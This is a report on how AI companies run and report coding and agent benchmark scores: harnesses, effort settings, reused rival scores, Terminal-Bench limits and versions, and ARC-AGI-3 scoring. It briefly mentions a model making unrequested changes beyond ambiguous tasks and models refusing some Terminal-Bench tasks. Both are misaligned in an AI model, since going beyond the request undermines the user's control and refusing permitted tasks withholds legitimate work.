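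Datacurve also runs a public leaderboard. It tests each model on the full set of tasks four times and reports the share of attempts that pass. According to Harbor's page on the benchmark, all the scores come from one harness, mini-swe-agent, which works with any company's models. Reasoning effort can still differ between entries.

Datacurve repeats the runs, so it can estimate the error in each score. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports June leaderboard scores of 70% ± 4 points for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 67% ± 6 points for GPT-5.5. The September scores from Google, Meta and OpenAI were within 1.7 points of one another, so their order could easily change if each company repeated its test. Anthropic's score was 6 to 8 points lower than the others, a gap that is harder to explain by chance.

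### What the companies disclosed

The table below gives the settings behind each score. The main sources are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some entries for Google and Meta come from Datacurve's leaderboard, or from Marie's descriptions of the companies' methodology pages and those in Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026). "Not stated" means that neither these sources nor the company's announcement gives the setting.

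| | Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 67.4% | 73.7% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Harness | Not stated | mini-swe-agent (leaderboard) | mini-swe-agent | Not stated |
| Reasoning effort | Max | High (leaderboard) | Max | Best result at any effort |
| Attempts per task | 5 | 4 (leaderboard) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Budget | Context of up to 1 million tokens; no other limit stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
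| Source of rivals' scores | Rivals' publications or leaderboards, as a general rule | Datacurve's leaderboard | Datacurve's leaderboard | Not stated |

Anthropic disclosed the most about its own run. It named Claude Code as the harness for its Terminal-Bench scores but did not name the harness for this run. It also gave a reason for the low score. Its staff reviewed failed attempts and found that Fable 5.1 had sometimes done more than an ambiguous task required, for example by rejecting invalid inputs. The hidden tests, often written with one reference solution in mind, failed work that Anthropic considered equally valid or better.

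Epoch AI, by contrast, says the tests check a program's behaviour rather than any specific implementation. Both descriptions could be right, because a test of behaviour may still accept only one answer when the task doesn't say what the program should do with a faulty input. But Anthropic had an obvious reason to look for faults in a test on which its model did badly. It also did not say how many attempts were affected, so readers can't adjust the score.

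The effort setting may also have affected Fable 5.1's DeepSWE score. On FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, the model did best at medium effort, because at higher settings it made small changes that nobody had asked for. Anthropic reported the medium-effort score for FrontierCode but only the maximum-effort score for DeepSWE, which similar unrequested changes may have lowered.

OpenAI states in a note that its scores are the highest achieved at any effort level. This avoids penalising a model that does worse when it reasons for longer, but it also favours lucky results. If a model's true score is 73% at each of four effort levels, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the four will on average be about 75%. OpenAI did not say how many levels it tried or how many times it ran each one, so the size of this effect is unknown.

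Meta used the same harness as the leaderboard, so its score is easier than most to compare with others there. However, Meta ran the test itself and gave no margin of error, and Tenten found that Muse Spark 1.3 was still missing from the leaderboard on 4 September. Customers also could not yet use the version behind the score, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that the "max reasoning" mode would come later.

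Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* claims that Gemini 3.8 Flash outperforms most larger models on DeepSWE, but does not give the test settings. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), refers readers to a separate methodology page. The leaderboard listed the model at 74% with high effort, so Google's 73.7% is probably the same result before rounding.

### Different scores for the same model

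Companies also published conflicting scores for a model that none of them was launching that week, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. One conflict was on OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 tasks that a model carries out on a virtual computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Each task has several checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for every checkpoint reached, and the strict score counts only tasks with all of them complete. These are the partial scores that three companies published for Opus 5:

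| Published by | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4% | August 2026 tasks, with further fixes to task setup and grading |
| OpenAI | 70.2% | August 2026 tasks that work offline, with official settings |
| Meta | 68.3% | Release and choice of tasks not stated |

Anthropic says that its 75.4% replaces an earlier score and is not directly comparable with results from earlier releases of the benchmark. It had found problems in the setup and grading, reported them to the benchmark's authors, and rerun its models with the fixes. OpenAI used the benchmark authors' own scores instead of the new one, and said in a footnote that it was avoiding Anthropic's modified tasks and grading.

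Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reports both partial and strict scores, but not the benchmark release used. Its 68.3% could come from older tasks, a different set of tasks or a different harness, and the published information isn't enough to tell which.

The ranking depends on which Opus 5 score is used. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the offline tasks, which is 2.4 points ahead of Opus 5 in OpenAI's table but 2.8 points behind the 75.4% that Anthropic reported. Muse Spark 1.3 is 1.4 points behind Opus 5 in Meta's table and 8.5 points behind Anthropic's figure.

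The gap was wider on AutomationBench, which tests models on business tasks in a simulated company, such as updating customer records. Zapier, the software company that made the benchmark, runs a leaderboard that uses a private set of tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported the leaderboard's score for Opus 5, 26.9%, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. The leaderboard counts a task as passed only if the model meets every requirement. Meta may have used easier tasks or given partial credit, but it did not say.

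Readers also cannot convert one set of AutomationBench scores into the other. Meta's score for Opus 5 is 1.9 times Anthropic's, but for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Meta's 46.7% is 2.4 times Anthropic's 19.6%. Opus 5 leads Sol by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and by 3.6 points in Meta's.

Testers can sometimes explain such differences if they publish enough detail about their runs. On Toolathlon, a test of using office and other software, Anthropic's scores for two of its models were more than three points higher than those on the public leaderboard. Toolathlon's developers had published records of their runs, and Anthropic traced the difference to attempts in which the leaderboard's harness had recorded nothing, which the leaderboard counted as failures. When those attempts were excluded, the two sets of scores agreed to within normal variation.

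### How companies reuse each other's scores

Companies assemble launch tables from several sources, though a table usually looks like the result of one experiment. Anthropic generally takes rivals' scores from the rivals' own publications or from leaderboards, and runs some tests itself. Google has had a similar rule since at least Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, which took rivals' scores from their own reports unless otherwise noted. Scores produced under one company's unusual test conditions can therefore end up in another's table. According to Marie, Google copied Anthropic's 75.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 from the Fable 5.1 announcement.

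Marie also found signs of copying in OpenAI's table. The table gives three Claude models 65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, exactly as in Anthropic's system card. The 67.4% for Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE also matches. But the row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 has more than one source. The 55.8% for Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's own result, while the 44.5% for Fable 5 matches the public leaderboard rather than Anthropic's own result of 42.0%.

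Mixing sources in this way can create apparent differences between models. OpenAI's DeepSWE row lists 69.9% for Fable 5 and 67.4% for Fable 5.1. The first score is probably from Datacurve's leaderboard, where Fable 5 had 70% in June, and the second is from Anthropic's own test in an unnamed harness. The table therefore can't show whether the newer model is worse at these tasks.

Rounding can also show where a number came from. Google and OpenAI both reported a DeepSWE score of 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* shows Google's figure), while Meta reported 73.0%. The public leaderboard displayed 73%, so Meta probably copied that figure and added a decimal zero.

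One good reason to reuse scores is cost. On the June DeepSWE leaderboard, Fable 5 cost an average of $21.63 per task at maximum effort, so running it four times on all 113 tasks would cost about $9,800. A large AI company can afford that, but independent researchers often can't.

A more important reason is that a company may not know how to get the best from a rival's model and has little incentive to learn. Tenten reports that Meta described its settings for other companies' models as a best effort, not necessarily what those companies would have chosen. Marie argues that quoting a published score can be better than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar or poorly tuned setup, if the company names the source and the test conditions are the same.

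Meta's earlier rule, described in its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, was to report either a rival's own score or Meta's attempt to reproduce it, whichever was higher. This protects rivals from a badly run test, but two scores in the same row can come from different conditions, and the score Meta chose may be higher only by chance.

Running everything again does not remove disagreement either. For HealthBench Professional, a set of doctors' questions, OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.8:

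| Model | Anthropic's score | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 56.4% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but OpenAI's scores are 2.4 to 4 points lower. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, so it leads Fable 5 by 2.5 points on OpenAI's scores and by 0.1 on Anthropic's. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose its grader to widen the lead, but most readers would attribute the larger lead to the models themselves.

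Marie's main objection is to unequal treatment, where a company tests its new model with its latest setup and compares it with older or less carefully tuned results for competitors. On FrontierCode, for example, which penalises changes outside the scope of the task, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and produce code that the project could accept. OpenAI disclosed this and said that it had not optimised the wording for the test. Anthropic had found that a similar instruction helped Fable 5.1 stay within scope, but published the score without it. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 0.9 points, which the instruction alone might explain. OpenAI also changed the harness settings for GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 puzzle scores.

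### How common the gaps are

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined in *Evaluation Cards* whether reporting is this patchy more generally. They built a tool that automatically collects published results and applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Most of the results come from Every Eval Ever, a shared data format and public repository for evaluation results. It has converters for the output of several common testing programs, and also includes results from leaderboards and submissions.

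The tool first groups the results that belong together. The same model might appear as "gpt-4" in one place and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another, and a "MATH" score might cover the whole benchmark or only its advanced questions. The tool therefore matches the names and records the scoring rule and which part of the benchmark the score covers. There were 50,461 entries, each a unique combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule.

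The tool then checks whether each entry reports a few settings needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these are the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agent benchmarks, where the model uses tools over many steps, they also include the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run. Of the 50,461 entries, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of these settings. The token limit was missing from 95.6% of entries and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent benchmark entry included the test plan or the limits on the run.

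These numbers cover only what the tool could find, and companies have disclosed more than that. Anthropic reported its default sampling settings and five trials in the prose of its system card, but if a converter or leaderboard picks up only the score, the tool counts the settings as missing. Reuel and colleagues found that AI companies' own results had 0.0% of the basic settings filled in, compared with 16.6% for outside testers' results on the same models and benchmarks. Some of that difference probably arises because outside testers more often use software that records settings in a standard form.

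The check can also be too strict or too lenient. It flags a missing temperature setting even on a benchmark where temperature makes little difference, as Epoch AI found for one model on GPQA-Diamond. But an entry can pass without describing the computer that ran the test, even though the computer can determine the result of some agent tasks.

A second measure, of how well each benchmark is documented, needs even more caution. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the desired information, equivalent to 3 of 28 fields. Much of this information comes from descriptions that another automated tool writes with the help of a language model, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore probably lacked a description, and its low score may reflect the tool's coverage more than the benchmark's own documentation.

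The audit also found that 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark had results from only one party. This figure could be somewhat too high, because the tool treats two reports as unrelated if it fails to recognise two names for the same model. But such errors would have to be extremely common to change the conclusion that most published scores have no second measurement in this record.

When there was a second measurement, the results often disagreed. The tool found 181 groups in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Among all pairs with more than one reporter, the rate was 7.2%. The higher rate is the better guide to what happens when two organisations measure the same thing, but it rests on very few cases and doesn't show that half of all published scores are wrong.

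The 5% threshold is also the same for every benchmark and ignores random variation. On DeepSWE, where the error was 4 to 6 points either way, two careful testers with identical settings would sometimes differ by more than the threshold. And if the tool wrongly merges two versions of a model, it reports a disagreement between testers when there is none. Some of the 94 disagreements probably have one of these causes, though neither would explain a gap like the one on AutomationBench.

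Agent benchmarks seem to have some of the largest gaps. Besides the missing plans and limits, results that only the model's developer had reported were more common on agent benchmarks (15.1%) than on safety benchmarks (0.8%).

### Templates for reporting results

Researchers have proposed standard forms to fill these gaps, including two with similar names. In EvalCards, a company fills in a short summary of how it tested a model. Evaluation Cards, the project behind the audit, builds its records mainly from public information.

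*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) presents a reporting template based on a review of 68 papers about reporting problems. Companies list the languages and types of input they tested and, for each ability, the benchmark, the scoring rule, the score and how the tester prompted the model. The template also has sections for safety tests and for risk assessments by outsiders. Dhar and colleagues want companies to publish the completed card wherever people get the model, and to set up a procedure for challenging its claims.

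They tried the template on three models. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has no scoring rule for six of its eleven ability scores and nothing under safety. The blanks make these gaps easy to see, but the template suits question-and-answer tests better than agent tests. A card for Fable 5.1's DeepSWE result would have places for the benchmark, the scoring rule and the score, while the harness, the time limit and the number of attempts would have to go in the footnotes.

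Reuel and colleagues were more concerned that companies would not fill in forms at all, since earlier documentation schemes had not caught on widely. Their tool therefore fills in what it can and shows readers what is missing, without grading anyone. Researchers can see which settings differ between two scores, and policymakers can read a plain-language summary. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 potential users, including engineers and policy staff, and got generally positive feedback, but they have not yet systematically tested how well people can use the tool. STREAM, another reporting standard, covers tests of dangerous capabilities.

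Every Eval Ever seems to be the most widely used so far, because Evaluation Cards depends on its records and 30 organisations had contributed results to the collection by the time of the audit. Reuel and colleagues were also working to connect their tool to Hugging Face, a website where many companies publish open models. None of the four launch announcements in September followed either template.

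Companies can also improve their tables without a template. In a later table for its Gemini 4 models, Google DeepMind labelled its computer-use scores "Offline subset" and added "(AA)" to its Terminal-Bench scores, apparently for the independent tester Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's September table similarly labelled its 70.2% for Opus 5 on OSWorld as coming from the offline tasks, but Meta's table had no such label for its 68.3%.

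## Terminal-Bench: fixing the computer, the time limit and the version

The team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has gone further than labelling scores and fixed many of the test conditions. Stanford University and the Laude Institute led the work on version 2.0, and nearly 100 developers contributed, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2025). *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) says that for official results, entrants had to attempt each of the 89 tasks five times and leave the limits on time, processors, memory and storage unchanged.

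In February 2026 Anthropic showed that two testers could respect the same memory limit and still get different scores.

### Memory limits

Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. The cause was how it enforced memory limits. The software that runs a container has one setting for how much memory to reserve and another for the level at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the figure in the task's specification, so a container that briefly needed slightly more was killed immediately. The company that hosts the official runs lets containers exceed the figure temporarily.

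Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The main results were:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | Just under 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
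| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect. A 2-point difference could easily be due to chance, but a 6-point difference almost certainly is not.

Up to about three times the specification, extra memory mostly prevented spurious crashes. The score hardly rose because most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had passed, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest probably came from approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as running heavy test suites or the package installation on bn-fit-modify.

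Anthropic therefore recommends that benchmarks specify both numbers for every task. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes, but narrow enough that scores at the two ends differ by no more than noise. On version 2.0, killing containers at three times the specification meets this condition. The extra memory may still help, since the experiment could have missed a real gain of a point or two. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

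The threshold of three times may not apply elsewhere. The size of the effect varied among Anthropic's models, and Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic also has the impression that pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because models respond more slowly when many people are using them, but hasn't measured this.

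### Eight hours for every task

Terminal-Bench's maintainers had problems with time limits earlier. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes an entry from the company OpenBlock Labs that seemed to have taken first place. OpenBlock had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks allowed five. This lengthened the limit on 75 of the 80 tasks and shortened it on three. The maintainers withdrew the score. OpenBlock then repeated the test with the correct limits and came first again.

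Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* later made the rules stricter. It treats altering the benchmark to gain an advantage as cheating, requires a full record of every passing attempt, and has an AI judge check those records for solutions copied from the internet.

Identical time limits can still be too short. In version 2.0, each task's author set its time limits based on how long their own solution had taken. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that in the repaired version 2.1, more than half of all failed attempts had run out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's harness, Gemini CLI, though different models ran in each. When several models were given up to 32 times as long, most of the timeouts disappeared. Most of the tasks still unsolved were ones that those models could not do in that setup, however long they had.

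For version 4.0, released in August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set time limits as well as memory and processors. The team ran the tasks with far more of each than they should need, then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a limit of 8 hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Snorkel AI, whose staff helped review the tasks, says some failures on version 3.0 happened because the limits were too low for the work.

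A generous time limit does not standardize token use or reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks and exceeded the maximum output length on others. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, which might have helped. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The harness still sets reasoning effort, as Snorkel AI notes, so two models can have the same 8 hours but do very different amounts of reasoning.

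AI companies helped choose these conditions and fund the leaderboard runs. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's account of the memory experiment, also ran the calibration for version 4.0, and Anthropic, OpenAI and two other AI companies gave grants toward the runs. Generous limits help models that are slow or use a lot of memory, whoever makes them. But Anthropic had published the method months earlier, and the maintainers discuss faults and repairs in public, so a rival that suspects bias can repeat the calibration.

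The same maintainers, however, place no limits on the computer or the time for a separate set of very large projects, because they want to see what any system can achieve, including teams of agents (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

### What the version number means

Even a carefully built task can have faults that appear only after release. A median task in version 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, according to Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*. Benchmark builders often leave known faults alone, since a repair makes old scores out of date and new runs are expensive. The maintainers' answer is a three-part version number that shows how much work an update requires:

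| Part that goes up | What changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | The task, or the computer and limits the model works with | Rerun |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The tests that grade the work | Regrade |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation and other details that don't affect scores | Reuse |

Since version 3.0, the model has worked in one container and the tests have run in another, which makes regrading possible. According to Terminal-Bench, the software saves the model's files between the two stages. If the tests change, maintainers can run the new ones on the saved files without paying for another attempt.

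Each task also has its own version number, so most updates affect only part of the benchmark. Suppose an update to the 66 tasks of version 4.0 changes the instructions of five and the tests of ten. The maintainers rerun five tasks, regrade ten and keep the results for the other 51. They could reuse much less in the move from 3.0 to 4.0, because it changed the limits across the whole benchmark. They also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight: two because every model in the latest generation solved them every time, two because models refused to do them, two because solutions were public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

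Scores can differ widely between versions. The tasks in version 3.0 are much harder than those in 2.1, so Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on 2.1 but 33.8% on 3.0, running in Claude Code both times.

### What 28 repairs did to the scores

The maintainers developed this approach after an audit of version 2.0. People and AI systems had checked its tasks before release, and testers had tried to cheat on them. Users still filed more than 50 fault reports within months.

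Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to sort through the evidence. One agent gathered the task files, records of earlier attempts and users' complaints. A second classified the fault and proposed a repair, and a third challenged the proposal and ran the reference solution to check that it still passed. Maintainers made the final decision. Their review was necessary because the accuracy figures imply that the agents flagged about 35 tasks, including only 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired.

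In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the tests did not match. Twelve depended on software packages or websites that had changed since release, and eight had too little memory, time or other resources. Some tasks had more than one of these faults.

Terminal-Bench (2026) released the repairs in May as version 2.1. Some made a large difference. On the polyglot-c-py task, the maintainers changed only the tests, and the pass rate across all models rose from 5% to 80%. Five such tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change. Pass rates fell on other tasks, such as overfull-hbox, where the rate went from 53% to 37% because a broken setup had been letting wrong answers pass.

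A faulty task can have more than one reasonable repair. The Chinese AI company Z.ai had already published its own corrections to 11 of these tasks. Where instructions and tests did not match, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the tests checked, while the maintainers more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues prefer changing the tests, because instructions that state what the tests check give away part of the answer.

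They then tested 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, with the largest gain for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The two weakest combinations scored slightly lower, probably because most of the repaired tasks were too hard for them in either version. But the ranking barely changed. Its Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.958. Without ties, the formula is

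ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places each combination moved and n is the number of combinations. With n = 19, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48. If all 19 had moved equally far, each would have moved about 1.6 places. The largest move was three.

Someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one could therefore have used either version, but the two gave noticeably different estimates of how much of this work a model can do. A company could also have compared its new model's score on 2.1 with its old model's score on 2.0 and reported several points of progress that came entirely from the repairs.

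No simple conversion solves this. The line that best fits the 19 pairs of scores is

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

so a score of 60% should become about 64.5%. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code ended up more than 7 points above the line.

The wide range of ability among the 19 also contributes to the high correlation. A model that scores 75% will stay ahead of one that scores 35% after almost any repair, while models a point or two apart can easily change places. Replacing the tasks can also reorder close competitors. On version 2.1, xAI's Grok 4.5 was less than a point ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, but on version 3.0 it was at least 3 points behind both.

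### The harness

Terminal-Bench still leaves the harness to the entrants. The choice can affect who comes first, as these scores from the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1 show:

| Model | In its own company's harness | In Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.5 leads by 0.3 points when each model runs in its own company's harness, and Fable 5 leads by 2.2 when both run in Terminus-2. The published margins of error are about 2 points either way, so neither lead is secure. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives two more scores for GPT-5.5 on the same version, 88.0% reported by OpenAI and about 81% obtained by Anthropic with mini-SWE-agent. The companies may also have used different limits or levels of effort, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

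Outside testers handle the choice of harness in different ways. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists its top models in a single harness, Terminus-2. Epoch AI's leaderboard shows only each model's best result from any harness, which favours models that people have tried in many harnesses.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tried to isolate the effect of the harness. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger collection that Alibaba released. The pass rates were close, but the number of tokens used for each solved task varied enormously:

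| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The largest difference in pass rate was 8 points, with an interval of 0 to 18. Each of the 50 tasks was attempted once, so a single task is worth 2 points. Reruns alone can produce gaps of this size. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they picked. Vats and Golev also stopped every attempt after 15 minutes and limited two of the harnesses to 40 turns, but they could not limit OpenCode in the same way.

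The fortyfold difference in tokens is probably exaggerated. Goose reports only a total, while the figures for the other two include all the text that the harness sends again with each request. Goose's total for Qwen works out at about 750 tokens a turn. That is very little for a harness that has to send the model its instructions, tools and task history every time, so the total probably omits some of this text. Vats and Golev consider the ratio sound because it compares totals, but the totals have to include the same text. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which they measured the same way, differ by a factor of only 1.4 for Qwen and 1.8 for MiniMax.

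A later study, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), added the missing reruns. It ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, mainly on SWE-bench Verified. Switching the harness typically changed the result on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did repeating the run with nothing changed. Switching the model changed the result on 26%. No harness was consistently best. The cost of a run differed between harnesses by less than 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for another.

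Some pairings of harness and model did affect scores. On the larger set of SWE-bench tasks, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response was cut off. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent. A single standard harness would therefore help some models and hurt others. Liu and Han's small check on Terminal-Bench 2.1 used one model and 50 tasks, of which the three harnesses solved 19, 20 and 20.

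Buchanan and colleagues found larger differences between harnesses on version 2.1, but most of them came from speed. With the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. When the limits were 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. The 8-hour limit in version 4.0 should therefore make the choice of harness matter less, at least for models that are slow in one harness and fast in another. It won't help where a harness changes what the model can do or remember, and on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 the harness changed one model's score far more.

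### Gaps between neighbours

Even with every condition fixed, a benchmark of this size can't reliably rank models with close scores. When the version 2.0 leaderboard had 26 entries, 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbours were within statistical noise. The entries from fifth to thirteenth place all scored between 62% and 67%. Entries further apart were easier to separate, and 77% of all pairs differed by more than noise.

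Extra attempts reduce the uncertainty in a score less than their number suggests, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Five attempts at each of 89 tasks make 445 results. If these were independent, a score of 65% would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. If all five attempts at a task always had the same result, there would be only 89 independent results, and the standard error would be 5.1 points. The actual standard error is between the two. To test a gap between two scores, a statistician can draw 89 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate both scores. If the order of the two scores often changes over thousands of such draws, it depends too much on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark.

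The margin next to a leaderboard score may not include this uncertainty. Snorkel AI says on its version 4.0 page that the margin reflects variation between runs, so it shows how much the score would change if someone repeated the same 66 tasks. That is enough for a reader who cares only about those tasks, but judging how two models would do on similar work requires a wider margin.

The newer versions have made this slightly worse because they have fewer tasks. Version 2.1 had 89, version 3.0 had a new, harder set of 74, and removing eight of those for version 4.0 left 66. Each task now counts for 1.5 points, up from 1.4 in version 3.0 and 1.1 in version 2.1. Outside testers may also make fewer attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* specifies three per task on version 4.1. In October 2026 Vals AI ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on version 2.1 with 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra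 second with 87.27%, a difference of about a third of one task. Both were run in the same harness.

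## ARC-AGI-3: two official scores for one model

When models have enough time, switching the harness usually changes a coding score by a few points. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, a change of harness raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, ran both tests and published both scores.

### Games without instructions

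ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026 and explains its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules that the player learned earlier.

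ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, and anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 55, which it has to send to the AI companies' computers during the test. It keeps the other 55 for its competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize included a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a person:

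level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by a mid-ranked player, such as the third-best of five who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level. The software stops any model that reaches five times the baseline, at which point finishing the level would earn only 4%. Taking fewer actions than the baseline earns a small bonus, but no game can score above 100%.

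Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. Suppose a model matches the human on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and four times as many on level 3, and never finishes level 4. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 11%

even though it completed three of the five levels.

Reasoning does not count as an action, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each move. But a model that forgets a rule uses extra actions to test it again, and a model that takes 1.5 times as many actions as a person loses more than half the points for the level. The later levels carry the most weight and depend the most on remembering earlier discoveries.

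### Why ARC Prize wanted no harness

ARC Prize at first said that its official leaderboard would use no harness. A simple program still passed grids and actions between the game and the model, but it gave the model no tools or strategies. ARC Prize wanted to measure how well a model handles an unfamiliar problem, rather than how cleverly engineers had prepared it for this test. The model was meant to start like a person who walks into the testing centre knowing nothing about the games.

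Early experiments supported this. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness seemed to contain strategies that helped in only some games.

Every model therefore received the same short prompt, which told it to win the game and said that its entire reply would be carried over to the next turn. The leading models all scored below 1% at launch. ARC Prize later changed this standard prompt slightly to invite models to keep notes, as it mentioned in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a thread announcing that model's score of 1.5%.

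### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI objected to this setup in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, but scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed much of the low score on how the harness handled the model's memory.

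On each turn, the harness sent the model the current grid and a history of the game. The model generated private reasoning, then a reply containing an action and perhaps a short note. The harness carried out the action and kept the reply, but discarded the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning contained a hypothesis that a block moves only when it matches its neighbour's colour, and the model replied only "up" to test it. On the next turn, the model's input would include the move and its result, but not the hypothesis.

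OpenAI's retained-reasoning setting leaves the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so its guess is still available on the next turn. OpenAI found that Sol then followed more coherent strategies, and that it spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch.

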